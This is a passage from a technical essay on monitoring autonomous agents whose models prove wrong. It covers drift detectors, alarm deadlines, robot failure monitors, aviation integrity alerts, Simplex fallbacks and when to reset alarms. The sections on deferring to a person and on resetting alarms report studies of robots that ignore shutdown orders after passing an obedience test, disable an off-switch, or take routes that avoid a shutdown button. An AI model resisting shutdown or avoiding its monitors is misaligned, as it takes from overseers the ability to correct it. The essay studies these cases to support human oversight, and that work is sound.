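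E-detectors can accumulate evidence over a long period without a window. Shin and colleagues prove that an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. The vehicle could average four, which test slip chances of 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 against 0.20. The detectors for smaller slip chances have smaller allowances, and the one for 0.25 begins to gain at a slip chance of 0.224. Each detector needs only one running total.

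With a threshold of a million and slips occurring at their average rate, this simple monitor detects a drift of 0.00001 per step after about 5,700 steps and 160 extra slips. A test given the slope in advance, with the same threshold, would detect it only about 600 steps sooner, after 130 extra slips. The simple monitor's chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 steps is at most 1 per cent.

Designers who do not want to choose bets can search for the best-fitting drift instead. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* presents a likelihood-ratio chart for a normally distributed measurement whose mean changes linearly. When the chart raises an alarm, it also estimates when the drift began and how steep it is. These estimates could help the agent judge how long it has before the environment becomes dangerous.

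Another option is scheduled re-testing, in which the vehicle tests each new batch of 1,000 steps once against the interval. If the slip chance stayed at 0.20, 100 such tests at the 1 per cent level would have a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Using a level of 0.01 per cent for each test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent. A batch then needs about 249 slips to trigger an alarm, compared with an expected 200. At this level, the vehicle has about an even chance of detecting a drift of 0.00001 per step by step 5,000.

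The scheduled test is much worse for sudden changes. A batch that turns icy partway through needs about 245 icy steps to reach 249 slips. If fewer remain, the alarm usually doesn't come until the next batch, more than 1,000 steps after the ice began. The vehicle could run both the scheduled test and a step-by-step e-detector, each with half the false-alarm budget. On ice, halving the e-detector's budget would add only about seven steps to its delay.

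## Can the alarm come before the harm?

An alarm prevents harm only if

detection delay + reaction time + fallback time < time to harm.

The reaction time runs from the alarm until the agent switches to its fallback policy, and the fallback time runs from that switch until the agent is safe.

Suppose each slip has a 2 per cent chance of damaging the vehicle. On ice, where the vehicle slips on 40 per cent of steps, the chance of damage is 0.008 per step and the average time to harm is 125 steps. The bet on 0.40 against 0.20 needs about 44 steps to raise an alarm at α = 0.01, which looks early enough. But the risk is the same at every step, so damage often comes well before the average. The chance of damage within 44 steps is

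1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.30.

On a road with a slip chance of 0.20, which the pessimistic policy already plans for, it would be 16 per cent.

Stopping also takes time. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, needs one step to react, and its fallback is to brake to a stop. Under its models each step of braking takes off at least 2 m/s, so the designers allow ten steps. On ice each step takes off only 1 m/s, so the same error that makes the alarm necessary also doubles the stopping time to 20 steps. Including the wait for the alarm, the total is 65 steps, with a 41 per cent chance of damage before the vehicle stops. If only one slip in 1,000 caused damage, the chance over the same 65 steps would be under 3 per cent, and the same monitor would be good enough.

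### What ten steps can reveal

Suppose the designers want an alarm within ten steps, when the chance of damage is still only 8 per cent. The data-processing inequality, which also gave the lower bound on expected delay, limits how often any test can raise an alarm that early, because summarising data cannot increase KL divergence. Here the data are ten steps of slips, and the summary is whether the monitor has raised an alarm.

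Ten steps on ice provide an average of 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 nats against the 0.20 model. Let β be the chance of an alarm within those ten steps on ice. Under the 0.20 model that chance is at most α, so

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)) ≤ 1.05.

For α = 0.01, the left side reaches 1.05 at β ≈ 0.37 and keeps rising as β increases. So no test with a 1 per cent false-alarm probability can detect the ice by step 10 with probability above about 0.37.

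Real tests do worse. The best possible ten-step test raises an alarm at six slips, or at five if they occur in one of a few particular orders. It detects the ice in 19 per cent of runs. The table compares it with the bet on 0.40, assuming both start when the ice does.

| Steps on ice | Chance of damage so far | Alarm from the bet on 0.40 | Alarm from the best test for that deadline | Limit from the inequality |
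|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 1% | 19% | 37% |
| 20 | 15% | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 44 | 30% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

Designers can get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones. Raising the alarm at five slips in ten steps would detect the ice in 37 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm probability of 3.3 per cent. Lowering the threshold to four slips would raise these figures to 62 and 12 per cent. Alternatively, designers can use a more informative sensor. An average delay of ten steps at α = 0.01 requires at least 0.46 nats per step, more than four times what slips provide.

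### Tests built for a deadline

The bet on 0.40 does badly at short deadlines because it maximises the long-run growth of the gambler's wealth. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) instead assign a reward to each possible alarm time and look for the bets with the highest expected reward. The alarm rule and its false-alarm guarantee stay the same. They prove that the gambler can choose each bet using only the current time and wealth without lowering the expected reward.

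One possible reward is 1 for any alarm up to a deadline and 0 afterwards. For one model against one alternative, Clerico and colleagues prove that the best test is the ordinary one with a sample size fixed at the deadline, run step by step as in Koning and van Meer's method. With normally distributed readings, this test never raises an alarm before the deadline. With slips, it can raise one earlier, but if the vehicle uses the simple rule of six slips in ten steps, about 70 per cent of its alarms on ice still come in the last two steps.

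A reward that shrinks steadily suits the vehicle better. If damage is equally likely at every step, the chance that the vehicle is still undamaged at step t is e^(−t/T), with T about 125 steps. Using this as the reward means maximising the chance that the alarm comes before the damage. Clerico and colleagues' recipe for a constant bet under such a reward gives a bet on 0.42 instead of 0.40 for the vehicle. They also give an upper limit on what any betting strategy can achieve, which is 72 per cent here at α = 0.01, so at least 28 per cent of vehicles suffer damage before the alarm. The bet on 0.40 is already within about two percentage points of the limit.

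If rewards are more urgent, the monitor may never raise an alarm on ice. With T = 5 steps, the recipe bets on a slip probability of about 0.80, so each slip multiplies the wealth by four and each step without one divides it by four. The alarm comes when slips outnumber other steps by four. This can happen as early as step 4, but it happens in only (2/3)⁴, or 20 per cent, of runs on ice. For the vehicle, the recipe is certain to raise an alarm eventually only if T is at least 1/0.105, or 9.6 steps.

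Clerico and colleagues' results require a known alternative. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) drops this requirement for observations in a fixed range and adjusts how aggressively the gambler bets based on the time left and the gambler's current wealth. In Clerico and colleagues' simulations of a coin with a heads probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4, an earlier method, STaR-Bets, usually did better than the method in *Learning to Bet*. STaR-Bets raised alarms much sooner than the optimal deadline test and detected the change almost as often by the deadline.

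All of these methods assume that the deadline is known, but the vehicle's deadline is counted from the start of the ice, which could be at any step. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) treats this version of the problem. It counts a detection after the deadline as a miss, because detecting a threat that has already struck is no use. The aim is to maximise the chance of detection in the window between the change and the deadline, for a given rate of false alarms. When the window is a single observation, the best method is the Shewhart test, which judges each observation on its own. For longer windows, *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) described finding the best method as an open problem.

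Ice is harder to detect quickly when the vehicle doesn't know when it starts. Suppose the vehicle checks its last ten steps after every step of a 10,000-step drive. If it raises the alarm only when at least nine of those ten steps were slips, the probability of a false alarm during the drive stays below 5 per cent. But ten steps on ice contain at least nine slips in only about 2 runs in 1,000.

### When the first contradiction is the harm

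Suppose all the vehicle's models predict that a bridge will hold, but it really has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing. Every observation before the collapse matches the models' predictions. A monitor that raised an alarm after some number of safe crossings would also raise it if the bridge were sound, and a sound bridge is more likely to survive that many crossings. The chance of an alarm before the collapse is therefore at most α, the limit on the false-alarm probability, whatever test the monitor uses. Safe crossings even count as evidence for the models, since 100 in a row are 2.7 times as likely if the bridge is sound as they are at the true collapse rate.

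A precursor can help if the models make predictions about it. If they all predict that the deck will sag by 2 centimetres or less and the vehicle measures 5, the measurement contradicts them while the bridge is still standing. Without a precursor, the protection has to be in place before the first crossing. The designers could limit the vehicle's weight or bar it from the bridge. They could also use an agent like Cohen and Hutter's, which avoids unprecedented events because some of its models predict that they would be ruinous.

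### How long a failure stays recoverable

In a simulator, researchers can return to the same moment and try a different response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They recorded 1,562 attempts at manipulation tasks, 262 of which failed by running out of time at step 220. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, and started 128,340 new runs from these states.

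In some of the new runs, the policy continued with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. In others, the arm first followed a scripted recovery of 20 to 30 steps: it froze, put down anything it was holding, drew back and settled. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of finishing in the remaining time was at least one half.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on a benchmark that alters the standard tasks. Only 14 of those failed runs included a state from which the policy could recover by continuing. Allowing the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. The last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 when the policy could only continue, and step 64 when the scripted recovery was also available. A monitor that looked for lack of progress raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average.

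The time to harm therefore depends on the fallback as well as the environment, and adding a fallback does not always help. Of π0.5's 55 failures, 25 were recoverable by continuing and 25 by the scripted recovery. In a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by continuing but only 41 by the script. The chance of recovery also did not always decline with time. It rose at some point in 8 of 20 failures that the researchers sampled more heavily.

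When the policy continued, every real monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. Some of this lateness is weak evidence about the monitors, because the opportunity to recover often ended early. An alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73 per cent of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

### What false alarms cost

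An early alarm can still do more harm than good if the monitor interrupts too many runs that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the limit when the response to an alarm is to stop, reset and try again. Let a reset cost 1 and each step cost c, and let C be the expected cost of completing the task without intervention. Let p be the share of runs that fail, and T_f the number of steps after which they fail.

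A failed run ends in a reset with or without the monitor, so an alarm at step t_d saves only the steps that remain. If the monitor catches a share d of failures, the average saving per run is

p · d · c(T_f − t_d).

Now take a run that would have succeeded at step T_s, and stop it at step t_fa. This saves c(T_s − t_fa) but costs a reset and a complete new attempt. If the monitor does this to a share f of the successful runs, the average loss per run is

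(1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

The monitor breaks even when the saving equals the loss, which gives

f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d · c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, p was 0.137, C was 0.297, and the 220 steps of a failed run carried a penalty of 0.227. An ideal detector that caught every failure at step 0 would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8 to 3.3 per cent, depending on when the false alarms came. For π0.5 the range was 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. The progress monitor caught 88 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but so late that its break-even rate was 1.0 per cent. The researchers had tuned it for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and on new runs the rate was 7.25 per cent.

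Standard scores did not reveal the problem, as the monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection accuracy and timing. In 15 cost comparisons, no monitor was shown to be cheaper than never intervening. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving in the two main tests. One monitor saved money in a weakened setting where 34 per cent of runs failed.

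The break-even rates are this low partly because a failed run in the study wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and the ideal detector always prevented it, that detector could interrupt more than half of the successful runs and still break even under the same formula.

Rare failures, by contrast, are a reason to set a lower false-alarm limit α. If one drive in 1,000 meets ice, a vehicle with α = 0.01 may stop needlessly about ten times for every icy drive. Those stops are worthwhile only if, on average, an alarm on an icy drive prevents more harm than ten needless stops cause.

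The monitors in *RESCUE* predict task failure rather than test a set of models. A robot can drop a block in an environment that its models describe perfectly, or succeed in one that contradicts them all. The experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about alarms that reject an uncertainty set. With suitable values, the cost calculation also applies to those alarms, but the recovery rates may not.

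### Warnings before the failure is visible

A monitor can warn earlier by predicting an action's effects before the robot carries it out. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAP, a monitor that uses two scores. A detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure, and a predictor estimates what that score would be after the robot's proposed actions. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

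To measure warning times, the researchers had a language model mark roughly when each failed run began to go wrong. On average, ReAP's alarms came before that point by 8.1 per cent of the run's length for the policy OpenVLA and 4.5 per cent for the policy π0. In a failed run of 535 steps, those leads are about 43 and 24 steps. These averages leave out the failures ReAP missed, about 14 of 75 for OpenVLA and 13 of 60 for π0.

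Other monitors were earlier or more accurate than ReAP, but not both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs completed without a false alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. With π0, Diff-DAgger raised alarms 12 per cent of the run's length before the marked point, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, against 0.87 for ReAP. With OpenVLA, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.81, against 0.77 for ReAP, but its alarms came almost half a run after the marked point.

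A warning before the visible failure may still come too late to act on. In *RESCUE*, among runs that had a state recoverable under continuation but ended with the robot dropping the object, the last such state came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A lead of 24 steps would have been too short there, though the tasks and policies differ. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe two other systems that measure the time left to act more directly. PREFAIL identifies the latest time at which acting can still prevent a failure in lifting and placing, and CheckVLA finds the time after which none of its repairs works.

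Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The predictor took 14 milliseconds on top of the policy's 67, so computation added little to the reaction time. But the alarms did not change what the robot did, so the experiment could not show whether they would have prevented any failures.

### Alert times in satellite navigation

In aviation, regulators set the permitted delay first and engineers build the monitor to meet it. EGNOS is a European system that corrects GPS positions and warns receivers about unsafe ones. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes the service as intended for transport where lives could be endangered if accuracy dropped below set limits without a timely warning.

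The relevant measure is integrity risk. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, define it as the probability that the position error exceeds an alert limit while the system still presents the position as usable, and no effective warning arrives within the time to alert. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the requirements, and *EGNOS SoL SDD*, an earlier issue of the service document, lists them:

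| Phase of flight | Alert limit, horizontal | Alert limit, vertical | Time to alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise over oceans | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Near the airport | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
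| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

GPS alone has a much looser limit. *GPS Performance* allows up to a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour that a satellite's ranging signal has an excessive error without a timely alert.

In *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, Renazé, Bourga and colleagues divide the six seconds between the aircraft's display, which gets 0.8 seconds, and EGNOS, which gets the other 5.2. A fault can begin just after one observation, so up to a second may pass before the next. Ground computers then process the data, the warning waits up to a second for the next broadcast slot, and sending it takes another second. They estimate that faster processing could reduce the total to 4 seconds, and that a new short alert message could bring it close to 2.5.

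People are too slow for this schedule. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, explain that automatic devices have to act without an operator. They also show how the risk limit determines the quality of the monitor:

permitted chance of a missed detection = permitted risk / chance of a fault.

For approaches with vertical guidance, the ground system's share of the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million. If the system developed a dangerous fault on one approach in 10,000, its monitors could miss at most one in 1,000 of those faults.

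EGNOS also has a safeguard that can trigger before an error occurs. An aircraft cannot measure its own position error, so its receiver calculates a protection level from the expected sizes of the individual errors. For vertical position on an approach, the protection level is 5.33 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds once in 10 million samples. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the receiver declares the system unavailable for that approach, even if the position is accurate.

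For approaches with vertical guidance, ICAO also limits the chance of losing the service to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not this limit. Even in the core of its area, it commits only to keeping the chance below 1 in 10,000, which is about 12 times the limit. ICAO's guidance still permits approaches that use such a system, with extra precautions against a loss of service.

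The integrity figures also depend on models. Engineers calculate the risk from assumed error distributions, correlations between errors, a list of possible faults and the probability of each. Yan and colleagues point out that if the list omits a fault, even a correct calculation can have little connection to real flights. Checking the figures by counting accidents would be slow, because it would take about 15 million approaches without an unwarned error to support a limit of 2 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence.

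## What can an agent safely do once its models are rejected?

An alarm shows that the agent's models are wrong, but not what is true. After slipping on 20 of 50 steps, the vehicle can reject every slip chance up to 0.20, but 0.32 and 0.48 fit the record about equally well. The slip count also contains no information about the steering. The agent still has to act, and its fallback policy may rely on the same wrong assumption that caused the alarm, as the vehicle's ten-step allowance for braking to a stop did.

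Every response to an alarm therefore needs assumptions of its own:

| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vehicle can stop in time, and standing still is safe | Braking takes twice as long, and traffic behind may not be able to stop |
| Return to a known place or policy | The way back is safe, and conditions there have not changed | The road behind may have iced over too |
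| Hand over to a person | The person is ready and can see the problem | The ice may be invisible to the person as well |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | The model behind the verification still holds | Ice may contradict that model too |
| Widen the uncertainty set | The wider set contains the truth | Ice may change the steering, which a wider range of slip chances leaves out |
| Learn a new model | The agent can collect the data safely | The data come from driving on ice |

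### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine in normal operation. A monitor switches control to the simple one before the machine leaves the region where the simple one can keep it safe. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

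*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the Boeing 777's two controllers. The normal controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

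Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. An unverified program sorts a list quickly, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. This fallback works whatever was wrong with the fast program. In a physical machine, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct, so the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and rejects the command if that state might be unstable.

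That prediction needs a model, and so does the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common design method in which engineers approximate the machine with linear equations and prove that the backup keeps this linear model stable. The Simplex architecture therefore protects well against faulty software in the complex controller, but a change in the physics can invalidate both the monitor and the backup. Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood et al., 2021) checks the backup's planned commands while the machine runs instead of requiring a verified backup, but this check also has to predict the machine's motion.

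*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using the Simplex architecture to address gaps left by testing and verification, including incomplete models. This can work only if the fallback controller is safe in environments that the agent's models exclude.

### Fallbacks that do not share the error

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, design a fallback for a machine whose physics has changed. They write the dynamics as

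ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the machine's state, u the control input, and f everything the linear model leaves out. In normal operation f stays within tight limits, and after a physical failure it stays within wider ones. A monitor estimates a smoothed version of f and raises an alarm when it exceeds what the tight limits allow. The fallback then uses an estimate of f to cancel part of its effect. In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft with a failure that tripled the size of f's terms, the monitor detected 99.9 per cent of failures within 0.2 seconds.

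In effect, this design has two uncertainty sets, one inside the other. An alarm means that the true model is outside the inner set, and the fallback is safe if the true model is still inside the outer one. Wang and colleagues assume that designers know the wider limits in advance and that sensors and actuators keep working.

The larger set restricts the machine even when no alarm occurs, because the machine must always be in a state from which the fallback can save it. Suppose a vehicle must be able to stop within ten steps of braking. Under its own models, it can do so from 20 m/s. If the fallback must also work on ice, where each step of braking takes off only 1 m/s, the vehicle can never exceed 10 m/s, even on a dry road. Adding ice to the set it plans against would restrict it more, because it would then also avoid roads that are dangerous only when icy.

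A fallback can also avoid the agent's error by working differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems can share design faults and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) trains a fallback to behave differently from the main policy by penalising it for visiting similar states. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the main policy learned to speed up and pass in front of the first oncoming car, while the fallback learned to slow down and pass between two cars.

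Lecerf and colleagues then enlarged the collision zone around the first oncoming car by 50 per cent, to represent a less certain sensor reading. The main policy now caused collisions, but the fallback was unaffected. The method assumes that the change is local. Ice across the whole junction could make both policies fail, and the fallback might suffer more because it has to brake. They left switching between the policies to later work.

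Switching controllers can also cause harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) warns that sudden switches can disturb sensitive devices such as pacemakers, and proposes blending the two controllers' outputs instead. But a gradual transition would take time that the vehicle may not have.

### Widening the set or learning a new model

The agent can use the data that triggered the alarm to help define a new uncertainty set. Suppose the vehicle uses Shekhar's e-process, which raises an alarm after about 66 steps on ice. The slip chances it has not rejected by then range from 0.20 to 0.63. If slips are independent and their chance has been constant throughout the record, this range contains the true chance with at least 99 per cent probability, even though the data determined when the vehicle calculated it.

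A pessimistic policy would then have to allow for a slip chance of 0.63. By step 500 the range would narrow to between 0.32 and 0.49, but if each slip has a 2 per cent chance of damaging the vehicle, 98 per cent of vehicles would be damaged by then. The agent is therefore safer acting on the wide range first and collecting more observations only if the fallback makes that safe.

### Reverting when rewards fall

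*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) studies a setting where a learner can return to an earlier policy. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information (the context), chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. Contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution, and an action does not affect later contexts. Many algorithms learn a model of the rewards and assume that the chosen class of models contains the right one.

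In one example, the context x is a random number between 0 and 1. The first action has an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while the second always has an average reward of 0.5. The algorithm FALCON+ fits straight lines to these rewards. Once it has a good line, it chooses almost perfectly, but those choices produce skewed data, which give it a worse line in the next period. Its performance oscillates, and its average regret, the reward it loses compared with the best choices, eventually starts to rise.

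Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, adds a test of total reward. It works in periods that double in length, and for each past period it calculates a lower confidence bound on the average reward of the policy it used. At selected rounds it checks whether

total reward ≥ t × (best such bound) − allowances for learning and chance,

where t is the number of rounds so far. If the check fails, it switches permanently to the past policy with the best bound.

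With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

√(KB) · T + (the cost of learning if the class were right).

Here B is the mean squared error of the best-fitting model in the class, under whichever way of choosing actions makes that error largest. The first term grows in proportion to T, so the learner may keep losing reward at a steady rate indefinitely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, because in some problems any learner that chooses actions through models in the class loses at least on the order of √(KB) per round.

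A test of reward can accept a model that a test of fit rejects. In the example, the best straight line for the first action is 1.5x − 0.25. Its typical error is 0.25, but it crosses 0.5 exactly where the better action changes, so choosing by it always gives the better action. With the paper's noise, a likelihood test could reject every straight line, including this one, after roughly 150 trials of the first action at evenly spread contexts. Safe-FALCON ignores errors that don't reduce reward. In the simulations, it switched only after more than 4,000 rounds, and its regret then stayed constant.

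However, a reward test can detect a problem only after losses occur. That may be acceptable when each loss is small and the learner can recover, but not when the first loss is a collapsed bridge. The past policy is also a good choice only because the distribution is fixed. If the road has iced over since the vehicle earned its best rewards, the policy that earned them may now be the most dangerous.

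### Deferring to a person

The rejected models may concern what people want instead of how the environment works. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. The preferences are weights on several features of each action. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can do better than one that always obeys.

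This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out features the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed.

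Milli and colleagues then give the robot a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence about the person's preferences. It would have if some set of weights makes the order the best choice. If it would have disobeyed too many of the ten, its model probably lacks something, and it obeys from then on. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well in the long run when the model was complete.

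The test can miss a wrong model. With ten actions and nine or more features, some set of weights almost always makes any given action the best, so the robot would follow every order. A robot that lacks one of the ten features therefore passes the test.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more serious counterexample. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it means to perform either. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's predictions look perfect. Afterwards, the robot performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores every order to shut down.

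Carey argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. In one of his games, a robot that takes orders from a person has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, and half of those cases lead to a loss of 50. Without the module, the expected result is negative whatever the person orders. Adding the module lets the person secure an expected gain of 0.9.

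Other work also makes deference depend on conditions that a misspecified agent may not meet. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) has a reason to let a person switch it off because it is uncertain about what is valuable. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that this reasoning requires the agent's uncertainty to be well calibrated and the person sufficiently rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the robot and the person see different things, the robot may have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. A handover after an alarm should therefore not depend on whether it is the best action under the agent's own models.

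### How fallbacks have performed

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a fallback in simulated traffic. They made a route planner issue faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead and replaced commands that would make the trip unsafe or impossible to complete with a fallback that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

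This raised the share of successful trips from 0.44 to 0.73 over 108 runs. Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 failures, and in all 30 the fallback had activated but was not enough. Detection was late or absent in only nine. Twenty-four of the failures involved unsafe driving, and 21 happened in dense traffic.

The analysis covers only failed trips, so it does not give the fallback's overall failure rate. Another result also suggests that intervening is not enough. A monitor that checked only the current state detected faults in 41 per cent of runs and called the fallback about 30 times per run, yet its success rate was still 0.44. The faults were in the commands rather than the physics, so the study does not show how well the fallback would work on a road its designers had modelled wrongly.

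*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports more successful recovery in trials with a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a tote. There were 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and predefined recovery behaviours corrected 13 of those 15. The robot completed 35 trials. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11.

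Neither set of trials produced a false alarm, but 40 real trials without one are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7 per cent per trial. The break-even rates in *RESCUE* show that false alarms at that rate could outweigh the benefit of the recoveries. A robot that misses a reel can also often try again, and its recovery behaviours rely on the reel and the gripper working as usual. Recovering from a missed grasp is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover once all its models are rejected.

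### Resetting an alarm

Once Safe-FALCON switches to its safe policy, it never switches back, and the published RSimplex procedure has no step for doing so. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the backup also stays in control in the traditional Simplex design. Its own design retrains the neural controller after a failure and lets it take over again. A permanent switch is simple to analyse, but it keeps the vehicle in its fallback even after a false alarm or after the ice has melted.

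An agent cannot safely return to its rejected models just because the evidence against them has faded. If the slip chance drops from 0.40 to 0.25, it is still outside the uncertainty set, but a gambler who keeps betting on 0.40 would now lose money, falling from a wealth of 100 to 1 in about 108 steps.

A better rule requires evidence that the danger has passed. The monitor can run the test in reverse, betting on a slip chance of 0.05 against 0.20. Each step without a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.19, and each slip divides it by four. This bet is fair at a slip chance of 0.20 and unfavourable at any higher one, so the probability that the wealth reaches 100 while the slip chance stays at or above 0.20 is at most 1 per cent. If the slip chance is 0.05, the wealth takes about 49 steps to reach 100. If it is 0.18, the wealth shrinks in the long run, and even the best bet would take about 3,600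 steps.

The reverse test needs observations, and a stopped vehicle makes none, so the vehicle may need a supervised drive to collect them. The test covers only slipping, so it cannot confirm that other parts of the models are right.

Resets also weaken the false-alarm guarantee. If the monitor restarts with α = 0.01 after each reset, ten resets allow a total false-alarm probability of up to about 0.1. Designers can keep the total at 0.01 by dividing 0.01 among the restarts. If they have widened the set to fit data from before the alarm, the monitor should test the new set only on later data.

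The agent should not be allowed to reset its own alarm, because it would judge the risk with the models it has just rejected. It may also have a reason to prevent the alarm. In another of Carey's games, a faulty robot that has to obey the shutdown button takes a route where the button is unavailable. Giving it as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing does not reliably prevent this, because it will avoid the button for even a slight gain. Similarly, a vehicle that counts time in its fallback as lost reward could prefer roads where the monitor has little to observe.

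That leaves the decision to a person or to a separate, verified module. Either one needs something new before returning control, such as a passed reverse test, a repaired part or an uncertainty set that now includes ice. Otherwise, after a reset, the vehicle relies again on the models that the data contradicted.
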